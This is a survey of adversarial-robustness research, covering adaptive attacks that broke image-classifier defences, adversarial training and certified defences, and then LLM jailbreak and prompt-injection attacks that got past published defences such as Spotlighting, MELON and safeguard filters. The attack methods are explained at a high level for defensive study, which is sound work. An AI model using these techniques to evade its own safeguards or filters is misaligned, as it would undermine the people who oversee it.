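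Passing these checks proves little. Some of the defences that fell in 2020 had shown no obvious sign of trouble.

### Thirteen more defences

By 2020 most designers of defences knew they had to attack their own work. The share of proposed defences tested with adaptive attacks had risen from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and then to nearly all. To see whether this had helped, Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry chose thirteen defences from leading conferences for *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* and circumvented them all. They contacted every team before publishing; twelve confirmed the results and one never answered.

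The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8/255, except where it says otherwise.

| Defence | Earlier tests | 2020 attack | What the earlier tests lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners Take All | 50.0% | 0.16% | Enough steps; a strong black-box attack |
| The Odds are Odd | Catches 71.4% of attacks | Catches none | An attack with ordinary confidence levels |
| Generative classifiers | Some images survive a budget of 25/255 | Always fooled | Focus on the one score that mattered |
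| Sparse Fourier transform | Over 75% on digits with 55 pixels changed | 14.8 changed pixels typically suffice | An attack through the clean-up step |
| Rethinking Softmax Cross Entropy | 24% | Under 0.5% | A loss suited to the new classifier |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | Under 5% | Stable arithmetic |
| Ensemble diversity | 48.4% at 0.01 | 0% at 0.01 | Enough steps: 10 instead of 250 |
| EMPIR | 13.5% at 0.1 | 1.5% at 0.031 | An explicit adaptive attack |
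| Temporal dependency (speech) | Unlimited attacks sometimes fail | Always fooled | Probably a working attack program |
| Mixup inference | About 57% | 43.9% | Gradients averaged at each step |
| ME-Net | 35% | 15% | Averaging over random masks |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, two versions | 30% and 55% | 11% and 37% | A loss that tracks success |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | Attacks succeed 8.5% to 32% of the time at 0.1 | 0%, with no attack detected | A simple objective |

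The k-Winners Take All defence masked gradients on purpose. In each layer it kept only the largest outputs, a tenth of them in the version tested, and set the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which outputs are kept, so the prediction changes abruptly and the gradient is useless to an attacker. The designers reasoned that if gradient attacks failed, weaker black-box attacks would fail too. They tested black-box attacks only by transferring examples from a separately trained copy of the network, whose inner workings can differ a lot from the original's.

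Tramèr and colleagues first ran the usual attack for 400 steps instead of 40. The loss swung up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by luck. So they plotted the loss close to a clean image, and saw flat stretches separated by sudden jumps. The gradient described only the stretch the image was on. They averaged it over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image, which smoothed out the jumps and showed the overall slope. A hundred steps of this attack cut the network's accuracy under attack from 50.0% to 0.16%. The designers had combined their defence with adversarial training, and the defence had cancelled the protection that adversarial training gives on its own.

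The Odds are Odd failed for a different reason. Its designers assumed that adversarial examples are fragile. The detector measures how far the predicted class leads the other classes, adds random noise to the image, and measures again. If too much of the lead disappears, it rejects the image. Suppose a clean image typically loses one point of its lead and the detector tolerates a loss of three. The detector would then catch both of the following attacks. An attack such as projected gradient descent keeps altering the image after the label has flipped and might build a lead of 60, of which noise removes 30. The Carlini–Wagner attack stops just past the boundary with a lead of 0.1, and noise sends the image back to its true class, leaving the wrong class six points behind.

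The designers had also tried an attack averaged over the noise. It produced sturdier examples, but they were still suspiciously confident. Tramèr and colleagues changed the goal instead. They picked an ordinary photograph of another class and altered the image until its logits matched that photograph's:

minimise ‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖²,

where z stands for the list of logits, x′ for the altered image and x_t for the photograph. An image with normal logits has a normal lead. This always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the images, or 10% when it used ten sources of noise. Averaging the new goal over the noise reduced that to zero, fewer alarms than the detector raised on clean images.

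### Why one automatic attack is not enough

The attack on k-Winners Take All would not have beaten The Odds are Odd, where the gradient was usable but the attack objective was wrong. Tramèr and colleagues found six recurring themes in their thirteen attacks, such as targeting the weakest component or choosing a better loss, but none applied to every case. They also stated an informal "no-free-lunch theorem" that, for any given attack, someone can build a non-robust defence that stops it. Many designers had unwittingly done something close to this by reusing an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

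AutoAttack, a fixed set of strong attacks that many researchers run as a standard test, had been tried on four of the thirteen defences. It succeeded only partly against two defences that the hand-made attacks broke completely, and it could not be applied directly to detectors.

A person also has to judge whether the attacker's objective makes sense. In one version of asymmetrical adversarial training, each class has its own detector and the highest score decides the label. The designers' attack tried to raise the highest score among the wrong classes, but it could do that by raising every score equally, which leaves the label unchanged. *Turning a Weakness into a Strength* tested its defence with an attack that combined four goals in one loss, which was too complicated to optimise. Tramèr and colleagues instead made a confident adversarial example and searched along the line between it and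 the original image for a point that passed both of the detector's checks.

Their conclusion that no tool can replace this work was about fixed programs. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether language models can write the attack for each defence, and rates the task as hard but not intractable for the models of early 2025. The no-free-lunch argument does not rule out a model that can do this work by studying a defence and revising its plan.

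### SABRE

SABRE, a defence that filters noise out of the input, appeared at a top security conference in 2024. Diallo and Patras, who designed it, reported that it cut the success of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 from 29% to 11%. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) pointed to two reported results that could not be right. Accuracy was about 93% at a perturbation budget of 0.5, which lets an attacker turn every image plain grey. On speech commands, the model was more accurate under attack (95.68%) than without an attack (83.57%). Carlini gave GPT-4 a screenshot and a published checklist, and it identified both problems.

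SABRE looked robust because its evaluation misused BPDA, a method that substitutes an approximate gradient where a defence has no usable one. SABRE's filter already had a usable gradient, but the test code replaced it with a cruder approximation. Carlini removed the replacement by changing one line, and robust accuracy fell to 0%.

The designers accepted that result and revised the code three times:

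1. They added rounding, with a home-made smooth version whose slope had the wrong sign almost everywhere, so that the gradient pointed away from adversarial examples. Carlini put a stand-in around it and again succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image, using a model he had trained himself. On digits rounded to pure black and white the attack succeeded only 21% of the time, but others had already got that down to 13% with rounding alone.
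2. They rounded the inputs to eight levels with no smoothing. The gradient was exactly zero and accuracy appeared to be 90%. Carlini switched the rounding off while computing the attack and back on for the final test, and accuracy was 0%.
3. They removed the rounding. The standard attack now *raised* accuracy to 100%, so Carlini reversed the direction of its steps, and accuracy fell to 4%.

Diallo and Patras replied to an early draft of the critique and objected to the use of GPT-4. They said accuracy was higher under attack because the filter acts more strongly when it finds more noise, and that clean recordings contain noise too. They accepted the theory about the grey images but said it did not guarantee that an attack would find such a change. This answer is weak because turning an image grey requires no search. They had also taken "adaptive attack" to mean picking the best of several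 existing attacks for each input, and had left attacks designed against SABRE for future work, so their evaluation was in effect only static.

### Ensemble everything everywhere

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) made a more careful case for its defence. The defence stacks noisy copies of an image at several resolutions, takes a prediction from many layers of the network, and combines the predictions with a rule called CrossMax, which keeps any one overconfident layer from deciding the result. The paper reported 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, without adversarial training. Attacks on the model also added recognisable features of the target class to the image, as they do on some truly robust models.

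A team including Carlini and Tramèr soon reported that an adaptive attack cut the defence's accuracy almost to zero. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds. Because of a bug, their code measured the allowed change in each round from the previous round's output instead of the original image, so the total change could grow from 8/255 to 160/255. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) identified the bug, and the attackers acknowledged it at once.

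They then joined forces with a second group that had been testing the same defence, and published corrected results. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, show how the accuracy fell on 100 test images as they improved the attack:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
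| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Computed on a copy that averages instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more averaging, a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The attack's biggest gains on CIFAR-10 came from removing CrossMax during the attack and from the final round of tuning, neither of which required a new idea. Zhang and colleagues also ran a test that the defence's designers could have used. They rebuilt the network's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then ran the original attack on the rebuilt network. The attack found only 60% of these examples, so it was too weak to show that the real defence worked.

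Fort's note, which responds to the faulty first report, describes a stronger version of the model that kept more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 under attacks within the proper budget. That is less than half of the 48% first reported, but it is consistent with the corrected figures because they come from a different model. Fort also questioned what counts as a successful attack. When he showed a lecture audience an attacked picture of a house and a short list of possible labels, most people chose "road", as the model had. If a change within the budget alters what people see, the model has arguably made no mistake. But he describes only two such images, and Zhang and colleagues found that some of their successful changes didn't look like any particular thing.

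To avoid repeating the bug, Zhang and colleagues saved the final images to disk and checked them with a separate program.

### A dummy for every class

In March 2026, Yu, Feng and colleagues' *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* broke a defence that had scored 58.61% against AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. The defence pairs each real class with a dummy class and trains the network to assign attacked images to the dummy class. If the network predicts "dummy cat", the system outputs "cat".

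An ordinary attack on a cat picture lowers the logit for "cat" until another logit is higher. Suppose it pushes "cat" down to 0, while "dummy cat" rises to 5 and "dog" is at 1. The attack has met its goal, but the system still reports "cat". To change the answer, the attacker has to get both cat logits below the highest logit of any other class. Yu and colleagues wrote a loss that pushes down both, giving more weight to whichever is larger at the time, and robust accuracy fell to 29.52%. That is lower than the 47% that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner measured for plain adversarial training in 2018, though on a different network.

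Some recent defences have done better under adaptive attack. *Keep It Real* (2025) tests defences that compress an image and reconstruct it. One was a classic case of gradient masking, but two that produce especially realistic reconstructions lost only a little accuracy. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) presents a defence for the image-and-text model CLIP and tests it by attacking the classifier and the defence's detector together. Robust accuracy on ImageNet fell from 39.6% to 27.2%, compared with 0.3% for the undefended model. When the attack gave ten times more weight to evading the detector, accuracy rose to 34.7% because the attack then put too little weight on fooling the classifier. A finer search over that weight might reduce accuracy below 27.2%.

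## Which defences have held, and how far can they go?

The claims made for two kinds of defence have largely held up under later attacks. Adversarial training trains a network on attacked images, and later attacks have done little more damage to the best-known version than its designers reported. Certified defences come with a mathematical proof, so no attack can break them within the terms of that proof. Both kinds work only against small changes to an image, and both reduce accuracy on ordinary images.

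### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that keep the loss low on average. Mądry and colleagues asked for parameters that keep it low even when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every image:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The expression in brackets is the attacker's problem, and the minimisation outside it is the defender's. Training alternates between the two:

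1. Take a batch of images and move each to a random starting point within the budget.
2. Run projected gradient descent against the network as it currently stands. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took seven steps of two brightness levels each, within a budget of eight.
3. Adjust the parameters to lower the loss on the attacked images, using their correct labels, and go on to the next batch.

The third step treats the attacked images as fixed, although the worst change depends on the network's parameters. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies this shortcut if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for a real network, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily in the experiments.

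The resulting network labelled 45.8% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under a 20-step attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests defences with stronger attacks, lists it at 44.04%, about 1.8 percentage points lower. Most of the defences that failed in 2018 and 2020 lost far more accuracy under stronger attacks.

Adversarial training has held up better partly because it adds nothing to the network that an attacker could work around, such as a rounding step, random resizing or a detector, and it leaves the gradient usable. The strength of the attack in step 2 matters just as much. A network can learn to defeat a one-step attack by distorting its loss so that the single step goes in the wrong direction, which is gradient masking again. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports an extreme case at a budget of 12/255, in which a network trained on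 one-step attacks classified 80% of ordinary images correctly but none under strong attack. A many-step attack with random starting points is much harder to misdirect, so the network has to move its decision boundaries away from the images.

### What it costs

The inner attack greatly increases the computation needed for training. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, put the computation for a training step with the usual ten-step attack at nine times that of an ordinary step. Researchers are still trying to make one-step training reliable, and *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) shows that they still have to guard against collapse. Its one-step method failed in about half of all runs. With an added safeguard, the method did not fail in any of the four test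 runs and reached 50.45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but a many-step method that used several times more computation did better.

Long training can also undo some of the gain in robustness. In an example from *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), robust accuracy on test images jumped at epoch 100, when the learning rate dropped, and then declined as training went on.

Accuracy on ordinary images falls too. Mądry and colleagues' network scored 87.3% on them, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 184 robust models with ordinarily trained networks of the same or a similar design. The robust models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. About half of these comparisons used a related design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. With exact matches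 only, the CIFAR-100 gap shrinks to 14.0 points.

### Randomised smoothing

Adversarial training offers no proof that a better attack won't succeed. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves a guarantee for a method that works with any classifier f. The method makes many copies of an image, adds random bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, runs f on each copy, and returns the class that f outputs most often.

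Let p_A be the probability that f names the top class on a noisy copy, and p_B the probability that it names the runner-up. Then no change with an L2 length below

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) = −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 ≈ 0.64.

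An attacker who changes the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, but the old and new clouds largely overlap. The proof uses this overlap to limit how much the answers of f can change between them. Cohen and colleagues worked out which f would lose the most from such a shift. With two classes, it is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to the direction of the shift. After a shift of length r, its probability of naming the top class is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ). In the example, that probability falls from 90% to 75% at r = 0.3 and reaches 50%, where the answer can flip, at r = 0.64. Every other classifier with the same p_A does at least as well. The proof assumes nothing about f, so it covers networks of any size. Nobody can prove a larger radius from the two probabilities alone.

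An attacker limited to a length of 0.64 can change one pixel value by 163 of the 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 values by five levels each. An attacker who changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture equally can change each by only 2.9 levels, so this guarantee does not cover the usual L∞ budget of eight levels. For a standard ImageNet photograph, which has 150,528 values, the limit is less than half a level per value.

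The guarantee also ensures only that the answer will stay the same, not that it is correct. It covers changes such as rotating the picture only if they stay within the radius. Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the defender has to estimate it from samples. If 100 noisy copies all get the same label, the defender can be 99.9% confident only that p_A is at least 93.3%, which gives a radius of 0.75 at σ = 0.5. Raising the radius to 1.9 takes 100,000 copies that all get the same label, which means running the network 100,000 times for one image.

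More noise increases the radius but hides details the classifier needs. Cohen and colleagues report this trade-off on ImageNet. Certified accuracy here is the share of images the classifier labels correctly with a guarantee that the label won't change within the stated radius.

| L2 radius | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Best noise level σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
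| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

Other certified defences analyse the network itself. As of 2019, exact methods could handle networks of only about 100,000 artificial neurons. One reason is that the exact calculation is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so no known method solves every case in reasonable time. RobustBench includes one CIFAR-10 model with a proof for the L∞ budget of 8/255. The proof covers 32.24% of the test images, and the model still classifies 32.64% correctly under attack, so its true robust accuracy is between those two figures. But it classifies only 44.73% of ordinary images correctly.

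### AutoAttack and RobustBench

For defences without a proof, researchers need a common test. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, chose AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in turn, each on the images that survived the ones before it:

- projected gradient descent with step sizes that adjust automatically, using the ordinary cross-entropy loss;
- the same method with a loss based on the gaps between logits, which doesn't change if a network multiplies all its logits by 100, as defensive distillation in effect did;
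- an attack that looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label;
- Square Attack, a black-box method that needs no gradient.

AutoAttack has no settings to tune, so a poor choice of settings cannot weaken the test. But a fixed attack suits only some defences, so Croce and colleagues exclude from their leaderboard networks that have zero gradients, use randomness or run an optimisation loop on each input. The leaderboard therefore consists mostly of adversarially trained models and provides little evidence about other approaches. It also accepts results from adaptive attacks. MeanSparse, an add-on for robust networks, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack and would have come first, but an attack using BPDA reduced its score to 73.10%.

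The table shows the best new CIFAR-10 result published each year at a budget of 8/255. The figures up to 2024 come from RobustBench and reflect any stronger attacks listed there.

| Year | Robust accuracy | Ordinary accuracy | Extra training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% | 87.14% | None |
| 2019 | 59.53% | 89.69% | Yes |
| 2020 | 65.87% | 91.10% | Yes |
| 2021 | 66.56% | 92.23% | Yes |
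| 2022 | 65.79% | 91.58% | Yes |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 93.27% | 50 million synthetic |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 93.68% | 300 million synthetic |
| 2025, not on the leaderboard | 74.97% | 95.76% | Synthetic |

The 2025 figure comes from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, by Wu, Song and colleagues. They replaced the usual type of network with a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, and trained it for much longer. They tested it only with AutoAttack, so a hand-made attack might lower the figure, as one did for MeanSparse.

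As of April 2026, the leaderboard had no entries from 2025 or 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks the 2024 model first. There is more room for improvement on harder datasets such as CIFAR-100, where the RobustBench record is 42.66%.

These numbers are upper bounds, but some evidence suggests that they are close to the true values for this kind of model. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* derives an attack called BETA from a different formulation of the problem, and BETA matches AutoAttack on the leading models.

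### How far would more computing power go?

Much of the progress since 2018 came from larger networks and more training images. Bartoldson and colleagues, who set the 2024 record, wanted to know how far that could continue. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images and fitted the results to a formula. With perfect synthetic images, it reads

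loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. Increasing N and D shrinks the first two terms but leaves E, so the formula predicts a limit. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that it corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%.

The formula helped them train more efficiently. One of their networks beat the previous record holder by about one point with the same training compute and less than a third of the parameters. But reaching 90% would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. Their record model used a little over 10²¹. The forecast extends a fitted curve a very long way, and a better method could change it, because the curve describes one family of networks and one training method.

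To find out whether the remaining errors were due to the network, three members of the team labelled the 2,629 attacked test images that their best model had misclassified. They got about 64% right on average. If people also labelled correctly every image the model got right, their overall score would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted limit.

Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid, because the attack had left no recognisable object of the right class. About four in ten of these seemed to show something else, and most people made the same mistake as the network. Excluding the invalid images raises the model's score to 79.49% and the estimated human score to 96.46%.

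The study shows that a budget of 8/255 is sometimes large enough to change what a picture depicts, so a perfect score isn't a sensible target. The match at 90% is weaker evidence because the sample was only three people, all from the research team. The attacks were also optimised to fool the network rather than people, so 90.46% does not measure how robust people are.

### What theory says about the limits

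Some arguments about limits start from geometry. Suppose that inputs have 3,072 values, each drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and that a classifier gets one input in a thousand wrong. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that at least half of all inputs lie within a distance of 3.1 from an error, although two random inputs are typically about 78 apart. Raising that distance to 10 would require an error rate of about 10⁻²³. The limiting case has a flat boundary, as in the proof for randomised smoothing.

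The theorem assumes that inputs spread out in every direction, but photographs don't. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) estimate in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that natural images of one CIFAR-10 class vary in only about 20 independent ways. The theorem therefore does not rule out a robust classifier for photographs.

Salvatore and colleagues blame the networks instead. They started from random noise and adjusted it until an ordinary network classified it as, say, a cat with at least 90% confidence. By one measure, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, compared with about 10 for natural images. If the images that a network classifies as cats fill nearly all of image space, then any picture of a dog is close to one of them. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets of such images had higher robust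 accuracy, but even the most robust networks' sets had far more dimensions than natural images do.

The calculation behind this account assumes that each class fills a randomly placed ellipsoid, which real classes do not. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid falls from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid gains dimensions. That is still a distance of about 7, whereas a change within the usual CIFAR-10 budget has an L2 length of at most 1.74. The model explains why more dimensions bring the classes closer together, but not why real attacks succeed with such small changes. The experiments may also overstate the number of dimensions, because the images started as noise, which varies in every dimension.

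Another argument is that robust learning needs more data, and a small example shows why. Suppose each image has 10,000 pixels. Each pixel has a mean of +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with independent bell-curve noise that has a standard deviation of 5. A learner reverses the signs of the training images from the second class, averages them with those from the first, and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier.

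One training image is enough to label more than 99.9% of new images correctly, because the classifier combines 10,000 weak clues. But an attacker can reduce the accuracy to almost zero by changing each pixel by 0.5, a tenth of the noise level. The weights learned from one image are mostly noise, and the attacker can exploit each of them. With ten training images, the noise averages out enough for accuracy under this attack, called robust accuracy, to exceed 99%. At the highest noise level where one image is still enough for ordinary accuracy, the number of images needed for robust accuracy grows with the square root of the number of pixels.

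This calculation covers one simple learning rule and assumes that pixels vary independently, which they don't in photographs, but experiments are consistent with its conclusion. Wu and colleagues trained a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 images alone and got 56.9% robust accuracy under a 40-step attack. When nine-tenths of the training images were synthetic, drawn from a pool of 50 million, robust accuracy rose to 73.8% and ordinary accuracy rose from 77.2% to 94.4%.

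*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on filters that screen a language model's prompts or answers for harmful content. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, such screening can be computationally intractable if the filter has only black-box access to the model. For example, a filter without the decryption key can't tell an encrypted harmful message from an encrypted harmless one, even if the model can read both.

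The proof assumes that some problems are too hard for any efficient program to solve, which is realistic because banks and web browsers already rely on similar assumptions. It also assumes that the filter is separate from the model. This is true of the standalone safeguard classifiers that some companies run, but not of filters that read the model's internal state. A developer can also block any text that the filter can't interpret, although this means refusing some harmless requests. The proof rules out a filter that is reliable against every possible prompt in every system, but it doesn't predict how often real attackers will succeed.

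### Do small changes matter to real attackers?

The objection Goodfellow made to the whole contest in his lecture also appears in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), which he wrote with Gilmer, Adams and others. They argued that defence papers had mostly studied "abstract, toy games" with no link to a specific security concern. Someone who wants to get a banned picture past a filter can use any picture that gets through, and doesn't have to start from a particular photograph and stay within eight brightness levels of it. Gilmer and colleagues saw no clear reason to treat errors caused by tiny changes as a different security problem from other errors an attacker could exploit.

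Like Carlini and colleagues before them, Croce and colleagues argue that resistance to small changes is necessary but not sufficient. Such resistance works as a minimum test where the attacker controls every pixel, but not for every system. The attackers who evaded PDF detectors in 2013, for example, could only add keywords to a file, so a defender did not need to resist the removal of keywords as well.

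Passing the test may not help much with other changes either. The RobustBench project's documentation, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench* page, compares models on CIFAR-10 pictures with heavy artificial fog. An ordinary network got 74.4% right, while three adversarially trained ones got between 22.0% and 38.8%. Adversarial training does help on average across many kinds of image damage, but a company worried about fog would have done better with the ordinary network.

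## Did the same cycle repeat with language models?

Chatbot developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that gradient attacks, which had worked so well on images, could get around that training. They used the gradients of open models to search for a string of characters that makes a refusal unlikely when added to a harmful request. They optimised each string over many requests and several models at once, and some of the strings also worked on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude, whose parameters they could not see.

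The strings looked like gibberish, and the first defences relied on that. Some flagged text that a person would be unlikely to write. Others had a second model paraphrase each message, which scrambled the string but left ordinary sentences mostly intact. Attackers soon used language models to write prompts in ordinary sentences. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) reports a test of paraphrasing on 300 harmful requests from a standard benchmark. The attack success rate fell from 34.0% to 31.3% on one small open model and from 21.7% to 13.7% on another.

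### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

By 2025 researchers had published many defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, and most of them had tested their defences on fixed lists of old attacks or with weak, generic search programs. Nasr and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, attacked twelve of these defences. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

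All their attacks repeat the same loop: propose prompts, score the defended system's responses, then keep the best prompts and revise them. The team ran the loop in four ways.

- **Gradients.** The attacker follows the model's gradients, as Zou and colleagues did. The team used this against only one defence, because such attacks are still unreliable on text.
- **Reinforcement learning.** A language model writes an attack, sees the response and its score, and tries again, up to five times per session. After 32 sessions on the same task, the team updates the model's weights to favour what worked.
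- **Search.** One language model rewrites the most promising past attempts, and another rates each result from 1 to 10. The search stops after 800 queries.
- **People.** More than 500 people entered an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

The twelve defences fall into four families. Three of the defences change only the prompt. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, and RPO adds a protective instruction optimised against known attacks. Another three (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign) train the model on examples of attacks. Four more (Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor) are filters that try to detect malicious text.

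The last two defences depend on a secret. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a hidden key while ignoring the incoming text, and flags the text if the model fails. MELON runs an agent twice, the second time with a harmless dummy request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same actions both times, something other than the user's request must be directing it.

Nasr and colleagues tested eight of the twelve defenses on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks in which an agent reads material that may contain injected instructions. These results are for Gemini 2.5 Pro, except those for MetaSecAlign, which is a retrained version of the open model Llama 3.3.

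| Defence | Static attacks succeed | Adaptive search succeeds | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| MetaSecAlign | 5% | 96% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |

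The prompting defences barely slowed the adaptive search. Spotlighting appeared most effective when it ran on top of MetaSecAlign, where static attacks succeeded 1% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded 99% of the time. PIGuard resisted the search longest, but it interfered so often that the agent finished only about half as many ordinary tasks as it did without a defence.

The remaining four defences did no better. Reinforcement learning attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. Against Data Sentinel, they made the model carry out the attacker's task instead of the user's with over 80% accuracy, about the same as without the defence. Nasr and colleagues compare the failure of the trained defences to that of early adversarial training on images.

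Knowing how the MELON defence worked made it easier to attack. With Llama 3.3 as the agent's model, the search succeeded 76% of the time without this information. With access to the MELON paper and code, it found injections that took effect only in the real run, and its success rate rose to 95%.

The results also depend on the underlying model. AgentDojo's static attacks never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini with no defence, so a static test would have made an unprotected agent look perfectly safe. The adaptive search succeeded 75% of the time with no defence and between 47% and 81% of the time with one added. GPT-5 Mini was still harder to attack than the other models.

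The contestants beat every challenge in the competition. Both people and the search program attempted 29 of the scenarios. The people together succeeded on all 29, and the program succeeded on 69%. This comparison favors the people, because the program had one run per scenario while hundreds of people could try each one. The best individual succeeded on 75%, and the other two people who tried all 29 did worse than the program.

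These results have limits. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attacker ample computing power, and against filters they let the search use the filter's confidence score, which a company need not reveal. They mostly tested defences one at a time, so the results are weak evidence of how a product with several layers would perform. They also used different benchmarks for different defences, so figures of 98% for one family of defences and 90% for another do not show which is stronger.

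They also left out defences that fix an agent's plan before it reads any untrusted material. In most of their scenarios, an injection could not have changed such a plan, so the attack would have failed. These defences suit only some tasks, because an agent often has to read untrusted material before it can decide what to do.

### What ten attempts can do

An attacker doesn't always need a cleverer method. If every attempt has the same independent chance p of working, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

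1 − (1 − p)^N.

Bayoumi and colleagues tested a layered defence that wraps each message in markers and safety reminders, then has the model reread its own answer in a fresh context and withhold it if it looks harmful. On the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, static attacks succeeded 9.7% of the time against this defence, and an attacker allowed ten attempts succeeded on 45.0% of requests. Without any defence, the corresponding rates were 34.0% and 74.3%. If each attempt had an independent 9.7% chance of success, an attacker with ten attempts would succeed 64% of the time. The measured 45.0% is lower, presumably because some requests are much harder to get answered than others.

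Most of that rise came from repeated attempts. On a sample of 100 requests, an attacker who never saw the model's replies, and knew only that each attempt had failed, got past the layered defence on 41. The defence also raised the model's refusal rate on harmless questions that sounded dangerous from 9.6% to 19.6%.

An earlier version of the defence protected only prompts that a classifier flagged as risky, in order to spare harmless users. The classifier passed 116 of the 300 harmful requests as safe, and those 116 accounted for 73% of all successful attacks. Any system that looks closely only at what a less thorough first check flags has this weakness.

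The same gap appeared late in 2026 in agents that operate a web browser. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested 21 combinations of agent type and defence against attackers who knew the defence and had up to ten rounds to refine a malicious pop-up. On average, the attacks succeeded about 92% of the time. The cycle therefore repeated for published defences, which had again looked strong in static tests.

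### Classifiers around a deployed model

A company that hosts its own model can put safeguard classifiers around it, change them at any time and keep their details private. Anthropic built such a system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One classifier checks the user's prompt, and another checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop the answer at any token.

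The name comes from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not discuss. For example, the model may explain high-school chemistry but not how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model wrote questions and answers for each category. Anthropic's team varied them by translating, paraphrasing and applying known jailbreak techniques, then trained the classifiers on the results. To cover a new danger, the team can edit the list and generate new training data.

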